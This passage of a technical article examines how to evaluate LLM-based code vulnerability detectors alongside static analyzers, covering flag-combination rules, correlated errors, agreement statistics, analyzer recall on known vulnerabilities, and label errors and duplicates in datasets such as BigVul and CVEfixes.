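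The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a vulnerability than to review a false alarm. Compared with using the model alone, requiring both the model and the check to flag the code avoids about 13 false alarms for each additional vulnerability it misses. Accepting a flag from either one adds 38 false alarms for each additional vulnerability it finds.

If missing a vulnerability is less bad than having to review 13 false alarms, requiring both flags is the best of these three options. If it is worse than having to review 38, accepting either flag is best. Between those limits, using the model alone is best. At 10 minutes per alert, the estimate from Tencent, reviewing 13 false alarms takes a little over two hours and reviewing 38 takes a little over six. Requiring both flags might suit a check that automatically blocks code changes, because frequent false alarms would lead developers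 to switch it off. Accepting either might suit a one-time audit of code that handles payments.

A team with reviewers doesn't have to discard anything. It can sort the flags instead:

| Who flagged the function | Functions | Vulnerable | Functions to read per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tool | 56.5 | 28 | 2 |
| Model only | 173.5 | 12 | 14 |
| Tool only | 117 | 3 | 39 |

Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when finding the next vulnerability would take more reading time than it is worth. In this order, a flag that the tool doesn't confirm counts as undecided rather than rejected.

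### When the model and the tool make the same mistakes

If the tool and the model make mistakes on the same kinds of code, the tool might confirm 40% of the model's false flags instead of 15%. The 28 confirmed vulnerabilities would then come with 76 false alarms, and precision would be only 26.9%. The fraction in the formula would fall from 4.7 to 1.75.

The tool's general error rate would not reveal the problem. If the tool also wrongly flags 114 of the safe functions that the model cleared, its error rate across all 950 safe functions is 20% (190 functions). Applying that rate to the model's 190 false flags would give an estimate of 38 false confirmations and a precision of 42%. The confirmation rates therefore have to come from functions that this model has flagged.

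Accepting a flag from either the model or the check also adds less when both miss the same vulnerabilities. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces many missed vulnerabilities to functions whose role the detector failed to identify. In one memory leak, the code allocates a message by calling `nlmsg_new`, then returns early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code searched the file of more than 17,000 lines, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as an allocation function.

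The researchers then supplied a list of each project's allocation and release functions. With it, CodeQL found 28 of 50 memory leaks, up from 3, Codex found 45, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. Such a list is worth preparing, but if the model and the tool both receive it, an error in it becomes another shared mistake, so a person should review it first.

### When totals agree but individual verdicts don't

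*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the results of two analyzers with human labels on 1,080 Python samples. GPT-4o wrote ten samples for each of 108 tasks, using a prompt that made it criticize and improve its own code. One reviewer labeled every sample, and a second independently labeled one sample from each task and agreed closely with the first.

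The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%. Although Semgrep's overall rate was close to the reviewers', its verdicts on individual samples matched theirs only 65% of the time, and CodeQL's matched 61% of the time. A tool that never raised an alert would also have matched 61% of the time, because it would have classified every sample as secure.

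The totals agree because Semgrep's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Its precision of 52% and recall of 54% imply that it missed roughly 190 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged roughly 210 secure ones, so about 400 of its verdicts are wrong.

Some matches also occur by chance. If Semgrep had picked its 40% of alerts at random, it would still have agreed with the labels 52% of the time:

0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40 ≈ 0.52

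Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved. Here it is (0.65 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.27, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

The figures are slightly inconsistent, because CodeQL's precision of 67% and recall of 34% imply that about 68% of its verdicts were right, not the published 61%. The labels cover only the weakness each task was designed to provoke, so a "secure" sample may contain another flaw, and alerts about other weaknesses can't be checked against the labels.

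In the same data, requiring two analyzers to agree raised precision to 76%, but recall was 30%. If they had found vulnerabilities independently, their joint recall would have been about 18% (0.34 × 0.54), so they largely found the same ones. Accepting an alert from either would raise recall only to about 58%, compared with 54% for Semgrep alone. A second analyzer is useful for confirming alerts, but it adds few new findings here.

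### Studies that use an analyzer as the oracle

Firouzi and Ghafari also reviewed nine studies of LLM-written code from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analyzers to score the code, and four of those had no manual inspection. One of the other four counted a sample as vulnerable if a reviewer, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it, so its ground truth included every false alarm from either tool.

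An analyzer's errors can affect some methods more than others and so change their ranking, as *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) shows. It scored 28,984 working pieces of generated code with both static analysis and attacks. The two disagreed on 36.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.25. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that an attack had broken and flagged 27% of the code that resisted. Methods of giving a model context from the repository also ranked differently under static analysis than under attack. Relying on static analysis alone would have rewarded code that merely contained defensive patterns.

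Its precision was nevertheless 87%, mainly because about three quarters of the code could be attacked, so flagging everything would have given a precision of around 75%.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, distinguishes a static label, which is a property of the checker, from a passed attack test, which is a property of the code. But a passed test covers only that attack. In *A.S.E 2.0*, variants of the original attacks broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted the originals. A test that compares only outputs can also miss a vulnerability. In an example from *DualGauge* (2025), a vulnerable program and a secure one both return nothing and exit normally, but the vulnerable one has already opened a forbidden file.

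A study can still use an analyzer to score thousands of samples if it describes the result as a count of alerts and checks a random sample by another method. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) calls its CodeQL score a proxy for security and reports that 40 outputs were inspected manually. Inspecting 40 outputs can reveal a serious problem with the score, but it can estimate an error rate only to within about 15 percentage points.

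### How many known vulnerabilities analyzers miss

Static analyzers have low recall on known vulnerabilities in real projects. Li, Jiang and colleagues used 265 such vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, covering eight weakness types. CodeQL found 37 of them, or 14%. Semgrep found 7 of the 215 it was tested on, and the Clang Static Analyzer found none of 110. Codex found 62% of the full set and Claude Code found 72%. The traditional tools found very few vulnerabilities that the LLM-based systems missed, so adding their alerts to an agent's would have raised recall very little in this test.

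Even a low recall can overstate a tool's performance if any alert in the right file counts as a detection. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 20,000 versions of C and C++ projects, half from before a security fix and half from after. They counted a version as flagged if the tool raised a relevant alert in any file the fix changed.

| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
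|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's F1 more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, from 0.12 to 0.29, but only because it flagged more code overall, whether vulnerable or not. Of these tools, only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable versions noticeably more often than fixed ones. A single Semgrep rule that matches any call to `memset`, which fills a block of memory, produced 63% of Semgrep's findings.

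Many of the alerts had nothing to do with the known vulnerability. For one flaw in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, the 2024 release of CodeQL flagged a possible overflow in a line that the fix didn't change, so the same alert appeared before and after the fix. When Tang and colleagues examined the cases behind the largest drops in score, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts involved a line that the fix had changed. These were extreme cases, so those shares may not be typical.

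A fixed version can contain other real flaws, so some alerts on it may be correct. But an alert that is equally likely before and after the repair can't confirm a prediction about the repaired vulnerability, because the fraction in the odds formula is then about 1. An alert counts as confirmation only if it matches the predicted weakness and the code responsible for it.

Silence was no more reliable. Every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% of the cases had recorded parsing problems or timeouts.

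### Wrong labels and duplicated code

Unreliable labels can make a comparison misleading even when the oracle is independent. Many vulnerability datasets label a function as vulnerable because a security fix changed it. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. One had been missing a check on the size of its output buffer. In the other three, the fix only added debugging messages, but BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four vulnerable.

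An LLM agent investigated 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in three datasets. It rebuilt the code from before the repair, tried to trigger the flaw, and repeated successful attempts on the repaired version. When an attack failed, the agent could reject the label only after showing that the disputed code had run and explaining from the source why the label was wrong.

| Dataset | Confirmed | Label corrected | Undecided or not tested |
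|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| DiverseVul | 56% | 11% | 34% |
| PrimeVul | 92% | 1% | 6% |

Two experts reviewed 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions. Their judgments supported at least 90% of the agent's sampled confirmations and corrections in each dataset. Others can repeat the experiments using the recorded inputs and logs, which makes these labels easier to trust than an LLM's opinion.

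The corrections lowered LineVul's measured precision on BigVul from 91% to 47% without any change to the model, while its recall stayed at about 81%. Precision was 76% when the corrected functions were left out of the test set instead of counted as safe.

Label errors can also make a useful check look harmful. In the example with 1,000 functions, the tool failed to confirm 12 flags that the labels counted as correct. If 8 of those 12 functions were actually safe, the check hid only 4 real vulnerabilities, but the score would still count all 12 as hidden.

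Some functions can't be judged vulnerable or safe from their own code. Zhang and Chen cite an audit by Risse and colleagues, who found 104 real vulnerabilities among 200 functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul and DiverseVul. None of the 104 could be judged by reading the function alone. A system given only the function should be able to return "undecided" in such cases, and the evaluation should report how often it does.

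*Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports that relying on static analysis for labels introduced significant noise into the VDISC and D2A datasets. A model trained on such labels can learn the analyzer's mistakes, and a check that uses a similar analyzer may then confirm them.

Duplicates cause a different error, because a model can memorize the answer if copies of a function appear in both the training and test data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found that 54% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in the CVEfixes dataset were redundant copies. Copies can also have conflicting labels. Across the three datasets in *VulValidate*, about 10% of the distinct functions labeled vulnerable also appear with a "not vulnerable" label, ignoring comments and spacing.

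Before scoring a check, a team should remove duplicates and keep all versions of a function on the same side of the split between training and test data. It should then review a sample of the items on which the check changed the model's verdict, without showing reviewers which system gave which answer. The sample needs to include apparent improvements as well as apparent mistakes, because reviewing mistakes alone would fix only the labeling errors that make the check look worse than it is.
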